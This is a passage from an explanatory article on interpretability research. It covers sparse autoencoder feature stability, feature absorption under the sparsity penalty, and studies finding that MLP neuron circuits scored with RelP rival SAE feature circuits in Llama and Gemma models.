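Researchers may be able to identify the stable features without dozens of training runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six statistics from a single run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 percent of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires training several SAEs first, so it doesn't show that a single run could achieve the same stability without a tradeoff.

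### Dictionary size and feature absorption

The features also depend on the chosen dictionary size. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that no size yields canonical units. Paulo and Belrose describe how a larger SAE may replace one feature of a smaller SAE with several more specific ones. A second SAE trained on the directions of the first can also break the first SAE's features into parts. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, features matched less across seeds when dictionaries were larger, so adding entries doesn't seem to bring SAEs closer to a common set of features.

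In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general feature should respond to "lion" too, but it may not.

The sparsity penalty rewards this behaviour. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with L" and $l$ the direction for everything else about lions, with both of length 1 and at right angles. The token "lion" then has the activation vector $g + l$. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

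| | Separate directions | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | $g$ and $l$ | $g$ and $(g + l)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Code for "lion" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| L1 cost | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active entries | 2 | 1 |

Both reconstructions are exact, but the absorbed code has a lower L1 penalty and uses fewer of the active entries that TopK allows. Other tokens are still reconstructed equally well, because "lion" always starts with L and the dictionary never needs $l$ alone. So the entry for $g$ detects words that start with L, with unexplained exceptions. This happens because the less interpretable dictionary scores better on the training objective, not because of seeds, noise or local optima.

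Absorption probably isn't the main reason that SAEs trained from different seeds disagree. Paulo and Belrose note that longer training increases absorption, yet it made their SAEs agree more. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but the available test was designed mainly for the residual stream, and they had trained on MLP layers.

### Circuits built from neurons

These problems would matter less if the network's own neurons could replace SAE features. SAE features had seemed clearly better for analyzing circuits, but the "neurons" in those comparisons were coordinates of the MLP output, which has no privileged basis. It may have seemed natural to compare the SAEs with coordinates of the vectors they reconstruct, which are MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream.

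Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with the MLP activations included. In one of their tasks, Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

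where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged out the circuit and kept everything else. This should score 0, since otherwise the rest of the model can partly do the task without the circuit.

The circuits made of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than those made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The remaining gap came from the method for choosing units. Earlier work used integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's importance by averaging its gradient over several steps between two versions of a sentence. These estimates can be noisy in deep models.

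Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP. RelP fixes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the MLP's activation function at their values for each sentence. Most of the network is then linear, so a single gradient calculation gives the contribution of every unit.

RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication in a gated MLP so that multiplying each input by its gradient divides the output among the inputs. Without the halving, each factor in a product such as $3 \times 2$ would receive the full output of 6, for a total of 12.

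With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons matched circuits of SAE features. RelP only slightly improved the circuits from SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and it did not improve those from SAEs trained on the residual stream. Part of the apparent advantage of SAE features had therefore come from a scoring method that worked less well on neurons.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, MLP activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and were competitive with SAE features. For the 2B model, increasing the SAE dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 entries made little difference. But none of the SAEs was trained on the MLP activations. An SAE trained there might have produced even smaller circuits, so the result doesn't show that neurons are the best possible units for that layer.

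Neurons do at least avoid an SAE's reconstruction error, which Arora and colleagues had to allow as an extra unit in the SAE circuits.

They also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question with an intermediate step. Their method found 257 neurons. They selected 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

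The main limitation Arora and colleagues acknowledge is that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, as their choice of 23 neurons out of 257 by hand illustrates. They call for better ways to group and describe neurons. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active in every dataset, and they note that their implementation uses computing hardware inefficiently.

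A small circuit can also contain neurons that are hard to label. One layer-19 neuron in the subject-verb circuit takes negative values for plural subjects in English. Its positive values seem to occur, less cleanly, with plural forms of the Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to". Arora and colleagues had to describe the positive and negative values of each neuron separately.
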